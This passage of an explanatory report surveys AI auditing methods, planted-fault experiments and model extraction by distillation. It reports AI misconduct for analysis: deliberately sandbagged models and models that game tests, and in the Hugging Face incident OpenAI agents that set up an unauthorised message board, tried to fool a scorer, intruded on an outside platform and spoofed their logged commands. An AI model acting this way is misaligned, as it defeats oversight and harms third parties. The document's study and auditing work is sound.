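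Gradient-based search is harder with text, because a word can't be changed by a small amount. Researchers have found approximations that work, and the prompts they produce often look like gibberish. Black-box searches tend to produce ordinary sentences, so an auditor who uses only those would probably miss these prompts. But auditors do not always need the gradients of the model they are examining. Casper and colleagues mention that some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from researchers who had optimised a prompt on an open model and then tried it on the closed ones. An auditor of a closed model can get some of the benefits of white-box access in the same way, if a similar enough open model exists.

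Auditors can also search for failures by altering the model's activations instead of its input. This can set off a backdoor even if the auditor can't guess its trigger. If the model still behaves well, that is better evidence of safety than a list of passed prompts. A failure is harder to interpret, because the altered activations might never arise from a real prompt.

Activations can also show what information a model has picked up. Casper and colleagues use the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Suppose an auditor worries that a chatbot gives different answers to conservatives and liberals. An auditor limited to queries can only collect examples and look for pandering, but one with access to activations can train a probe to detect from them whether the user has mentioned being conservative or liberal. If the probe fails, Casper and colleagues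 argue, this is stronger evidence that the model will reliably not pander in this way.

A failed probe would not prove that the model ignores the user's politics. The probe may be too simple to find the information or may read the wrong layer, and the model may react to other cues, such as a user who mentions going to church or cycling to work. In practice, the probe will usually succeed, because a capable model that has just read "I'm a conservative" needs to represent that fact to follow the conversation. As with the Danube probe, success doesn't show whether the model uses the information. To find that out, the auditor would have to change the relevant activations and see whether the answers change, or send the same question twice with different politics, which requires only queries.

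*Fine-tuning* can help auditors distinguish a model that refuses to explain something dangerous from one that doesn't know how, since both may give the same answer. If a little further training makes the model explain it, the auditor learns that the model already had the knowledge. Casper and colleagues consider this especially useful for models whose weights people can download or whose developers sell fine-tuning. However, it is difficult to tell whether fine-tuning uncovered an ability or taught it.

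### Experiments with planted faults

To count how many faults an auditor misses, researchers have to know what the faults are. They therefore train a model to have a known fault and ask people who don't know about it to investigate. These deliberately faulty models are called "model organisms", a term borrowed from biology, where it refers to species such as fruit flies and mice.

Marks and colleagues ran an influential early test, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Their model had a hidden objective related to reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing what the people who set the score intended. According to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), four teams with different access investigated the model, and three found the objective. This shows that auditors can uncover a hidden objective, but it is weak evidence about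 the effect of access. The teams also differed in skill and in the leads they happened to follow, and nobody can separate these causes with only four teams and one model. The same teams also can't repeat the test once they know the answer.

Sheshadri and colleagues used AI agents as auditors instead of people because agents can start afresh as often as necessary. They built 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 implanted behaviours. One model flatters its users, another subtly favours Russia's geopolitical interests, and a third invents citations about AI safety. Each behaviour was trained into four models in different ways, and it is much harder to draw out of some models than others. None of the models readily discloses its behaviour when asked.

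The auditor was an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, and it could always chat with the model. Each run had a fixed limit on how much the agent could write, after which it made ten guesses. The run counted as a success if any guess described the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues added one tool at a time and ran each combination 16 times on every model, for a total of 896 runs per combination.

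| Tool added to plain chat | How it works | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | The agent writes prompts and reads the answers | 35.5% |
| Text completion with a helper | A second AI model writes many pieces of raw text for the audited model to continue | 58.0% |
| User sampling with a helper | The audited model writes what a user might say | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with a helper | The audited model continues answers that the helper has begun | 51.6% |
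| Petri | The agent reads reports from an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | The tool shifts the audited model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools need no access to the weights or activations, but they need more than an ordinary chat window. Members of the public usually cannot begin the chatbot's answer or make it write the user's side of the conversation. A developer could therefore offer "black-box access" that left out the best tools in this experiment. Without the helper, these three tools did no better than plain chat, with success rates of about 35 per cent.

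White-box tools helped on only some of the models. On the group easiest to audit, the five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. They made little difference on another group, and they lowered the success rate by three to four percentage points on the models best at resisting questions. They did not match the best black-box tools in any group.

White-box tools were very useful in some cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when the conversation turned to specific legislation. In one version of this model, the auditing agent discovered this in 1 run out of 16 using plain chat. A sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into features that people can label, raised this to 8. It found features connected with regulation and criticism of government, and the agent then asked about AI policy. An activation oracle, a language model that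 answers questions about another model's activations, raised it to 14, but two of the black-box tools reached 15. Another model gave only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic. None of the white-box tools helped the agent discover this, while user sampling revealed it because the model kept writing messages from users who claimed to work at the company.

These results come from one base model and a fairly small auditor. Sheshadri and colleagues also point out that the behaviours came from narrow fine-tuning, which probably makes them easier to find than faults that emerge gradually during ordinary training.

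Human auditors struggled with a harder version of the task. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models, two of which were sandbagging, or performing below their real ability on tests. Another team tried to work out which ones. Sandbagging matters because developers use tests of dangerous abilities to decide which safeguards a model needs. The auditors had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes to look for signs of deception in the models' activations.

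The auditors classified one model correctly. They suspected all three honest models and said they were confident that only one model was fit for release, but that model was sandbagging. The probes had given strong and consistent warnings about it, while the auditors had missed the sandbagging when they read the transcripts. But the probes also reacted to harmless habits of speech in other models. The auditors couldn't find a clean way to correct for this, so they didn't trust the probes enough to rely on them.

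The auditors then got another 80 person-hours and permission to fine-tune the models. Training a model on a single correct example often restored its hidden ability. This exposed the sandbagging model they had missed, and they ended up classifying two of the five models correctly. Taylor and colleagues later found that the same method would probably have exposed the other sandbagging model if the auditors had had time to apply it to the right task. But some of the honest models also improved. One gained ten percentage points on a science test, so the auditors continued to suspect it.

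Fine-tuning was therefore better at removing sandbagging than at proving it, and Taylor and colleagues recommend using it to remove sandbagging in the short term. A developer who wants to know what a model can do may not care whether a low score came from concealment or lack of practice. The experiment had only one team of auditors and ten models, counting both the practice game and the real one, so it cannot give reliable success rates for any method. The team that prepared the models was also trying to deceive the auditors, which may have made these models harder to catch than models that begin sandbagging by accident.

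### Why more access does not always help

It may seem odd that extra information could fail to help an auditor, let alone do harm. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, give a mathematical account of when it can help. Let *D* be the auditor's record of queries and answers, *V* the model's own explanation of its answers, and *W* the output of a white-box tool. The auditor has to predict the model's answer *Y* to a new input *X*. If Acc\* is the accuracy of the best possible predictor, then

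0 ≤ Acc\*(*D*, *V*, *W*) − Acc\*(*D*, *V*) ≤ √(½ · *I*(*Y*; *W* | *D*, *V*, *X*))

The left-hand side means that an ideal auditor never does worse with the tool, because such an auditor would ignore it whenever it was useless. The term *I* on the right measures how much the tool's output reveals about the answer beyond what the auditor already knows. If it reveals nothing new, even an ideal auditor gains nothing. A real auditor may do worse with the tool, by believing misleading output or wasting time on it.

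Zhong and colleagues tested how much a model's own explanations matter. They trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules. In one scenario, the model decides whether to violate a safety policy, and its rule might depend on how closely people are watching, whether the system keeps logs and how risky the action is. A third of the models were also trained to explain their rule truthfully, a third were trained to explain it falsely, and a third were not trained to explain it. An AI auditor saw ten of a model's decisions, with or without the output of one tool, and had to predict its other decisions.

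When the explanations were true, asking the model worked at least as well as any white-box tool. When they were false or missing, gradient-based tools improved accuracy by three to five percentage points, while sparse autoencoders and two other white-box tools gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues found that gradients tracked the facts that determined the decision, while the other tools mostly reflected which facts were in the prompt. This supports Casper and colleagues' concern about relying on a model's explanations, but the gain was small, and the auditor had full access to a small model that followed a simple rule.

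Auditing experiments are also hard to compare because models differ in how readily their outputs describe their flaws. *How to train your model organism* (2026) examined models with planted medical biases and found that black-box audits succeeded more often when a model more readily described its bias (a correlation of 0.79). An experiment will therefore make querying look more effective, and leave less for other tools to find, if its models readily describe their flaws.

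#### Noise and misreading

Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce relevant evidence without helping the agent that used it. Honesty steering was the clearest case of a harmful tool. It often made models admit to misconduct they did not engage in, and the agent then pursued these false leads instead of asking questions that would have worked. In other cases the evidence was good but the agent failed to interpret it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the tests it had seen. A sparse autoencoder found features related to competitive programming problems, which was a strong hint, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and never tried the kind of problem that would have revealed the cheating.

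Agents underused black-box tools too. Those with access to plain text completion did not use it at all in two thirds of their runs. The helper models worked so well partly because they made that decision for the agent. Some of the disadvantage of white-box tools may therefore be an engineering problem, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may benefit more from the same tools.

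However, stronger auditors did not close the gap in *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, August 2026), a study by Anthropic researchers and an Anthropic fellow. The study examined odd behaviour that had arisen naturally in two open-weight models. For example, Google's Gemma 3 27B misread a short piece of code that picked a random number. The code's inputs were named "max" and "min", and Gemma wrongly described them as the limits of the range in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", it made this mistake once in 30 attempts.

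Karvonen and colleagues turned such experiments into a prediction test. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, read the original conversation and a proposed change to the prompt, then estimated how likely the change was to substantially alter the behaviour. In some runs it could also use an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder or a natural-language autoencoder, which describes activations in words. They measured success by how often Opus gave a higher probability to a change that mattered than to one that did not. Guessing would score 0.5.

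Opus scored 0.814 on Gemma with the conversation alone and between 0.808 and 0.812 with the tools. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did not gain from the tools either, and the score of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 0.793 to 0.654 with the natural-language autoencoder. The researchers also had another model try overnight to improve the prompts and settings for each tool, without success.

The tools influenced the predictions, but the good and bad effects roughly cancelled out. In one example, the tools correctly showed that Gemma's explanation of a piece of code came from a memorised association rather than from the surrounding text. In another, Gemma had filled in the name of a Twitch channel that the user never mentioned, copying it from elsewhere in the prompt. The tool's descriptions suggested a link to famous streamers instead, which led Opus to the wrong prediction.

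Karvonen and colleagues think this is partly because the tools usually described the relevant part of the prompt and the resulting behaviour, but hardly ever the connection between them. When a change did alter the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder stated the cause in only 0.6 per cent of cases. It gave vaguer clues more often, but Opus could already find most of that information in the conversation.

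#### Planted faults and natural ones

The same kinds of tools had done well in earlier experiments with planted faults. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning a model to have one unusual habit leaves conspicuous traces. If someone trains a model to keep a particular word secret, the word may be active inside the model even in unrelated conversations. An auditor can then look for concepts that don't belong. Two ordinary words in the prompt caused Gemma's mistake about the random numbers, so there was no out-of-place concept to find.

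Results from planted faults may therefore overstate how well these tools work on natural ones. But the new test includes only behaviours with a fairly clear cause that a change to the prompt can confirm, and anyone who can query the model could make that change. White-box tools ought to be most valuable where no such check exists, for example when an auditor wants to know whether a model behaved well only because it recognised a test. Karvonen and colleagues regard failure on the easier problem as a bad sign for the harder one, which seems reasonable but is not conclusive.

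They also let the tools read activations but not alter them, and left out gradients. This matters because reading and intervening have had rather different results. The most disappointing results come from tools that translate activations into something people can understand. Gradients helped in *Pando*, and fine-tuning helped the auditors of sandbagging models more than anything else did. Results for steering are mixed. It did badly when Sheshadri and colleagues used it to make models honest, but it worked better in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026), which used it to look for bias. The method steers a model along a chosen concept and measures how much its predictions change. It often found substantial bias where a standard input-output test had found little, and a different black-box test then confirmed that the risk was real. This fits Casper and colleagues'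 warning that a system could pass a simple discrimination test and still be biased. It also suggests that auditors could use the internals to decide where to look and queries to check what they find.

None of these experiments gives auditors everything at once. Sheshadri and colleagues added one tool at a time and did not include fine-tuning, so their results do not show what a skilled team could do with the weights, several months and a free choice of methods.

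### What auditors of real systems could see

Outside the laboratory, auditors rarely get full white-box access, and the best-documented cases involve other kinds of information. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes tests by two government bodies, Britain's AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. Early access helped its team understand how the system fitted together, and the team later attacked the released version. It found two new vulnerabilities that could let an attacker control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. The team at first thought the vulnerabilities were useless to an attacker because of OpenAI's other protections. It then combined the vulnerabilities with a technique for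 hijacking the agent, and the resulting attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. The team's knowledge of both conventional security and AI seems to have mattered most.

AISI had deeper access for its work on safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI provided unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, versions of its models without some of their usual restrictions, and its internal policy on biological misuse. It also let AISI read the reasoning traces of the models that monitor conversations for danger, and switched off particular protections on request. Casper and colleagues had complained that black-box auditors cannot test a system's filters separately from the model behind them, but AISI could do so with this access. In the terms used earlier, the access was a mixture of grey-box and outside-the-box, and none of it required weights, activations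 or gradients.

AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. It found jailbreaks (ways of getting around a model's restrictions) that worked across many requests, and gaps in the product's configuration that let harmful content through without triggering moderation. OpenAI says that the additional access made the search more efficient and uncovered some failures that malicious users would have found much harder to reach. The access is therefore useful for finding weaknesses early, but some of the weaknesses were less urgent than they looked to testers who had it. By the end, according to OpenAI, attacking the full system took sophisticated techniques, and developing the attacks set off so many warnings that an ordinary user would probably have lost their account.

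CyberScoop reported that in similar tests, Anthropic gave both governments' researchers access to Claude at several stages of development and to the classifiers it uses against jailbreaks. The UK AI Security Institute said its evaluations had benefited from the in-depth access both companies gave it, including non-public tools and details of the safeguards. No second team tried the same task without this access, so we don't know how many of the problems it would have found.

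#### The Hugging Face investigation

The most detailed account of what outsiders can learn from a company's records is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). It examines an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI to find out what had happened. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research. They took no payment from OpenAI for the assessment.

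The investigators received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning traces and 1.2 million entries from a message board that the agents had set up without permission. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers. They could not search the company's systems themselves or query the unreleased model behind about 95 per cent of the agents. According to OpenAI, its own researchers could not use that model at the time either. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the report, though the investigators could state whether it had removed anything important.

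The message board showed that around 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the attack. The reasoning traces helped explain why. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way, and they were looking for a way to fool the automated scorer. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. An investigator with only a list of the agents' actions could easily have concluded that stealing the answers was the main aim.

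The traces also helped show that the records were not entirely reliable. Some agents had found a way to make it look as if they had run a different command from the one they actually ran. In one transcript, a command that should have printed "REAL" printed "SPOOFTEST", and the agent noted in its reasoning that the trick had worked. Wijk and colleagues found such substitutions in about 7 per cent of the transcripts. All were small, obvious tests, but the investigators could not rule out having missed subtler ones.

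What the investigators could find depended heavily on which records OpenAI gave them. For the first two visits, they had about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third, they received nearly 1,200, selected by a simple search for use of the message board. They checked a random sample of messages against the transcripts and estimated that their collection included the agents responsible for well over 95 per cent of the board's activity. After each return visit, they substantially expanded and revised their report.

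Wijk and colleagues could not read all the transcripts themselves, since many ran to millions of tokens. They relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. OpenAI provided the computing, worth roughly $400,000, for free. The analysis agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and they often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying. The researchers did not catch the analysis agents lying, but were not confident they would have noticed.

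The agreement with OpenAI excluded some questions that a fuller audit would cover, including how the behaviour arose in training and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Auditors could not have answered the second question from the transcripts anyway, because the transcripts only record what the agents did when many of their tasks were impossible and a message board was available. Someone would have to run the model again to find out what the agents would do without those conditions.

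## How much of a model can be copied from a view of its internals?

The investigators who studied the Hugging Face attack read reasoning traces that OpenAI's customers never see. OpenAI withholds these traces partly because competitors could train their own models on them. Gradients and logits also reveal information about a model. How much they reveal depends on the kind of model, and for the simplest kind, one gradient is enough to copy nearly all of it.

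### Copying weights from gradients

A linear model multiplies each of its *d* inputs by a coefficient, adds up the results and adds a constant:

*f*(*x*) = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*

Its gradient with respect to the inputs is the list of coefficients, whatever the inputs are. One gradient reveals all the coefficients, and one output then reveals *b*. Someone who sees only outputs has *d* + 1 unknown numbers and learns one equation from each query, so copying the model takes *d* + 1 well-chosen queries. The lender's formula has only two inputs, so the gradient saves few queries: (2, −3) supplies two of the three unknown numbers. For a formula with 500 inputs, one gradient replaces about 500 queries.

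A company can reveal gradients without meaning to share its model. If the lender tells a rejected applicant that each missed payment lowered their score by three points and that another 10,000 of income would have raised it by two, its explanation also reveals the formula. Many tools that explain an image classifier's decision by highlighting the most influential pixels also rely on gradients.

Milli and colleagues studied this conflict between explanation and secrecy in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (2019). They proved that gradients also expose a small neural network with a single layer of hidden units:

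*f*(*x*) = Σᵢ *v*ᵢ · max(0, *a*ᵢ · *x*)

Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of the inputs, *a*ᵢ · *x*, and passes it on only if it is positive. While the same units stay on, the network behaves like a linear model, and its gradient is the sum of *v*ᵢ*a*ᵢ over those units, where *v*ᵢ is each unit's output weight. If the gradient jumps from (2, −3) to (2, 1) as the input gradually changes, and a unit has just switched on, that unit's contribution must be the difference, (0, 4). Someone who finds all these jumps can rebuild the network. Milli and colleagues showed that for *m* hidden units, the number of gradients needed grows roughly as *m* log *m* and does not depend on the number of inputs.

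Other researchers then showed that withholding the gradients of such a network only slows the copying. An outsider can estimate a gradient by changing the inputs slightly and watching the output, and later work extended this approach to deeper networks. But Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, explain why none of these methods works on large language models. A language model takes a series of tokens as input, and nobody can change a token by a tiny amount. Most of these models use smoother functions than max(0, ·), so there are no sharp jumps to find. They also contain components that the methods cannot handle, are many times larger than any network copied this way, and return outputs with limited precision.

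An interface that returned exact gradients would remove the first of these obstacles, and perhaps the last, but not the others. Gradients from a large model might still reveal a good deal about it, but we can't infer how much from the results for small networks.

### What the logits gave away

The last step before a language model's softmax is linear, however complicated the earlier layers are. Those layers turn the prompt into a list of activations, *h*, and the model multiplies this list by a fixed matrix of weights, *W*, to get the logits:

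*z* = *Wh*

The matrix has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The number of entries in *h* is the model's width, which is much smaller than the vocabulary. The first LLaMA models, for example, had 32,000 tokens and widths between 4,096 and 8,192. In the smallest of these models, the 32,000 logits can therefore vary in only 4,096 independent ways.

A toy model with five tokens and a width of two shows what an outsider can learn from this. It completes sentences about which sea a river flows into.

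| Token | Row of *W* | Danube, *h* = (3, 1) | Dnieper, *h* = (1, 2) | Thames, *h* = (−1, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | (2, 1) | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| Mediterranean | (1, 1) | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Baltic | (1, 0) | 3 | 1 | −1 |
| Caspian | (1, −1) | 2 | −1 | −4 |
| North | (0, 1) | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The outsider sees only the five logits for each river, not *W* or *h*. But in every row, the Thames logit is exactly twice the Dnieper logit minus the Danube logit. The logits for any other river will also be some combination of the Dnieper and Danube columns. Since two columns produce all the others, the outsider can conclude that the model's width is two.

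The same columns also give the outsider a usable version of *W*. With the Danube and Dnieper logits side by side, the row for "Black" is (7, 4), the row for "Mediterranean" is (4, 3), and so on. This matrix produces the correct logits for the Thames from the activations (−1, 2) instead of (−1, 3). It equals the real *W* multiplied by an unknown two-by-two matrix. Carlini and colleagues proved that nobody can resolve this uncertainty from the logits of an ordinary language model, because changes to the earlier layers can offset such a multiplication and leave every output the same.

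In a real model, rounding errors prevent any set of logits from being an exact combination of others. Carlini and colleagues therefore counted the directions in which the logits varied by more than rounding could explain. For Pythia 1.4B, an open model, the count stopped rising at about 2,048, the model's true width, even as they sent more prompts. They tested six open models and came within one dimension of the published width on five. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, they got 757 instead of 768, and further analysis showed that the model effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

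The researchers then tried five of OpenAI's hosted models, with the company's permission. OpenAI's interface returned the log-probabilities of only a few top tokens, but it also let customers make chosen tokens more or less likely. Each feature looked harmless, but the researchers combined them to reconstruct the complete list of logits.

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of copying the final matrix |
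|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | Not published | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (1106) | Not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. The researchers copied the final matrix only for ada and babbage, then deleted the data.

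This was the first time anyone had extracted precise information about the weights of a deployed language model, but the information covered only a small part of the model. In Llama 3.1 405B, for comparison, the final matrix holds about 2.1 billion of the 405 billion weights, or half a per cent. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extract the layer below, because the steps before the final matrix are not linear. They also saw no immediate practical use for the matrix. A competitor would learn the model's width, which gives a rough idea of its size, but could not run the model.

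OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces to block the method or make it more expensive. Every defence that Carlini and colleagues considered has some drawback for honest users. For example, a provider can stop customers from adjusting the probability of particular tokens, but some customers use that feature to keep a model's answers to a fixed set of options. Adding random noise to the logits makes them less useful to everyone. After the changes, ordinary customers got less of this kind of information, though researchers had told Bucknall and Trager that they needed more of it.

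Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta discovered the same weakness independently in 2024 and estimated GPT-3.5 Turbo's width at about 4,096. Their 2025 paper, *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, showed how logits also reveal the effect of the normalisation step just before the final matrix. They extracted this from small models but judged doing so infeasible for models of the size that companies sell. Logits have therefore exposed the end of a large model, but nobody has used them to copy the rest.

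### Copying abilities instead

Carlini and colleagues distinguish two aims a copier might have. Fidelity means the copy gives nearly the same output as the original for every input, while accuracy means it does as well as the original at some kind of task. Most competitors would be satisfied with accuracy. They don't need a model that makes the same mistakes as Claude if it programs equally well, and they can try to build one without learning any of Claude's weights.

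The usual way to copy a model is distillation, in which a developer prompts one model, the teacher, and trains another, the student, on its responses. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, points out that many developers use distillation legitimately to make smaller versions of their own models, and that some, including OpenAI, sell tools that let customers distill the provider's models with its permission. The disputes are about competitors who distill a model without permission, which developers call adversarial distillation.

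#### Why reasoning traces are worth more than answers

Suppose a user asks the teacher how many zeros 100! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 100) ends in, and it answers "24". Its reasoning trace might show that each zero needs a factor of five, that 20 of the numbers are multiples of five, and that four of these (25, 50, 75 and 100) contribute a second five. A student trained only on the answer learns that 24 is correct here, but training on the trace gives it a method that also works for 200!.

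The training calculation shows the same difference. A student usually learns by minimising

*L* = −Σₜ log *p*(*y*ₜ | question, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁)

where *y*ₜ is the teacher's token at position *t* and *p* is the probability that the student gives it. With only the answer, the sum has one or two terms. With the trace, it might have sixty, and each of them pushes the student towards the next step of a correct solution. Florian Tramèr, a security researcher at ETH Zurich who also worked on the logit study, made a similar comparison in eWeek's *AI Model Distillation Explained*. It is much harder to learn mathematics from a book that gives only the final answers than from one that works through each step.

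A trace can be useful for training a student model even if it doesn't accurately describe what happened inside the teacher, because the student only has to learn a method that works. Doubts about faithfulness therefore make traces less useful to auditors, who need an accurate description, but do little to reduce their usefulness to competitors.

#### Why developers hide them

When OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it showed only summaries of the model's reasoning and cited competitive advantage as one reason. Other large developers of closed models now do much the same. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an issue brief from an industry body, calls reasoning traces a prime target for copying.

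Developers also give a safety reason. A student may learn the teacher's abilities without learning to refuse dangerous requests, and its developer may not add safeguards of its own. Anthropic reports from its own research that a distilled model can gain dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even if the copied conversations contain little about those subjects. This is plausible, since skill at long chains of reasoning is useful in many fields. It also happens to support the policy that best protects the company's sales, and both motives can be real. (Visible reasoning may help people get past a model's safeguards too, which gives developers a further reason to hide it.)

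### The campaigns of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of large-scale distillation. According to its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), they generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. Anthropic attributed each campaign to its company "with high confidence", based on internet addresses, payment and account data, and in some cases reports from other firms that had seen the same activity.

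Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. DeepSeek used Claude to grade answers as well as write them, which would have let it train a student model by trial and error, using Claude's grades as the reward.

Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) gave much larger numbers. Anthropic again stated its attributions with high confidence, this time to seven Chinese companies, and provided figures for five of them.

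| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | Over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

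The daily averages for Alibaba and Moonshot assume that their figures cover all three months. DeepSeek's daily traffic was more than three times Moonshot's, but its total was lower because that total covers a much shorter period.

According to Anthropic, Alibaba collected Claude's reasoning and used it to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment. SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, and Anthropic thinks MiniMax set up a reselling service to collect such transcripts.

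Some of the conversations these companies used came from customers who did not know Claude was involved. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and presented its answers as their own. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. The conversations included customers' names, company documents and working passwords. Anthropic could see all of this, so the customers' secrets reached a second company, which they had not chosen.

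#### What the US government added

In a joint advisory on distillation published the same month, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) state that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They add that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, an earlier version of the model that now leads the open-weight rankings.

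They also argue that distillation is the core of these companies' AI development. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which is rather weak evidence. The number of exchanges shows how much material a company collected, but not how much worse its model would have been without it. Anthropic's figures have the same limitation, and also include some traffic that did not directly train a student model. For instance, Zhipu used most of its exchanges over one ten-day period to clean up data it had already collected.

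Some dates in the advisory are also hard to reconcile. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the list includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in September 2025. Every Claude model on the list is also newer than the original R1 and V3, so the agencies may have meant later versions of those two models. These problems don't undermine the main accusation, which agrees with what two companies report from their own records, but they are a reason to be careful with the claims about particular models.

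#### OpenAI's hidden reasoning

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes a campaign aimed specifically at the model's hidden reasoning. The operators got the model to reproduce reasoning that should have stayed hidden, without breaking the company's encryption or getting into its databases.

Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that the activity began at a low level on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July, OpenAI saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users. By 28 July, when the company says it fully stopped the operation, the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000. OpenAI has not said how many of the 16,000 attempts succeeded.

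OpenAI attributes a "core cluster" of the activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot AI, but says it is unclear whether all the activity was connected. Johnson notes that OpenAI published no technical evidence for the attribution and declined to share more "for security reasons". Anthropic did describe the kinds of evidence it had used. Outsiders can't check either company's conclusions, but the accusation against Moonshot is more credible coming from both companies and the US government than from any one of them.

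### Does hiding the reasoning work?

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November, includes an experiment on how much a model's hidden reasoning is worth to a competitor. The teacher was a model in GPT-6 Astra's class, working on programming and defensive cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI trained one copy of a student model on the reasoning summaries that users can see and another copy on the full traces. It then gave both a small amount of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers.

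Both students took two cybersecurity tests, SEC-bench Pro and ExploitBench. ExploitBench measures how far a model can exploit known weaknesses in software such as browsers. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026), a Japanese news report on the results, gives the scores. The reasoning budget is the approximate number of tokens the student could use.

| Test | Stage of training | Reasoning budget | Trained on summaries | Trained on full traces |
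|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Before reinforcement learning | 520,000 | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| ExploitBench | After | 520,000 | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| ExploitBench | After | 16,000 | 18.0% | 13.6% |
| SEC-bench Pro | Before reinforcement learning | 520,000 | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro | After | 520,000 | 30.6% | 38.4% |

The student trained on full traces did better on both tests than the student trained on summaries when they had plenty of tokens for reasoning, but worse on ExploitBench when they had few. One possible explanation is that it had learned to reason at length and ran out of tokens before it finished, while the other student had learned to be brief.

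OpenAI concludes that protecting the traces limits the transfer of abilities, and these results support that. But after a little reinforcement learning, the student trained on summaries scored 30.6 per cent on SEC-bench Pro, more than twice what the student trained on traces had scored before reinforcement learning. On ExploitBench the lead was smaller, 26.2 per cent to 20.3. A company that can run its own reinforcement learning can therefore recover much of what it loses when a developer hides the traces, though it would do better with the traces as well. The experiment used one student model and one training procedure, and OpenAI plans to try others.

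#### Fewer successful attempts

OpenAI also measured how often an attacker could extract the hidden reasoning. In its internal tests, AI models acted as the attacker, adapted to the responses, and had only the information available to an outside user. Their average success rate at extracting reasoning from an earlier request was 54.0 per cent against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2 per cent against GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning from the current request, the rate fell from 22.9 to 0.9 per cent.

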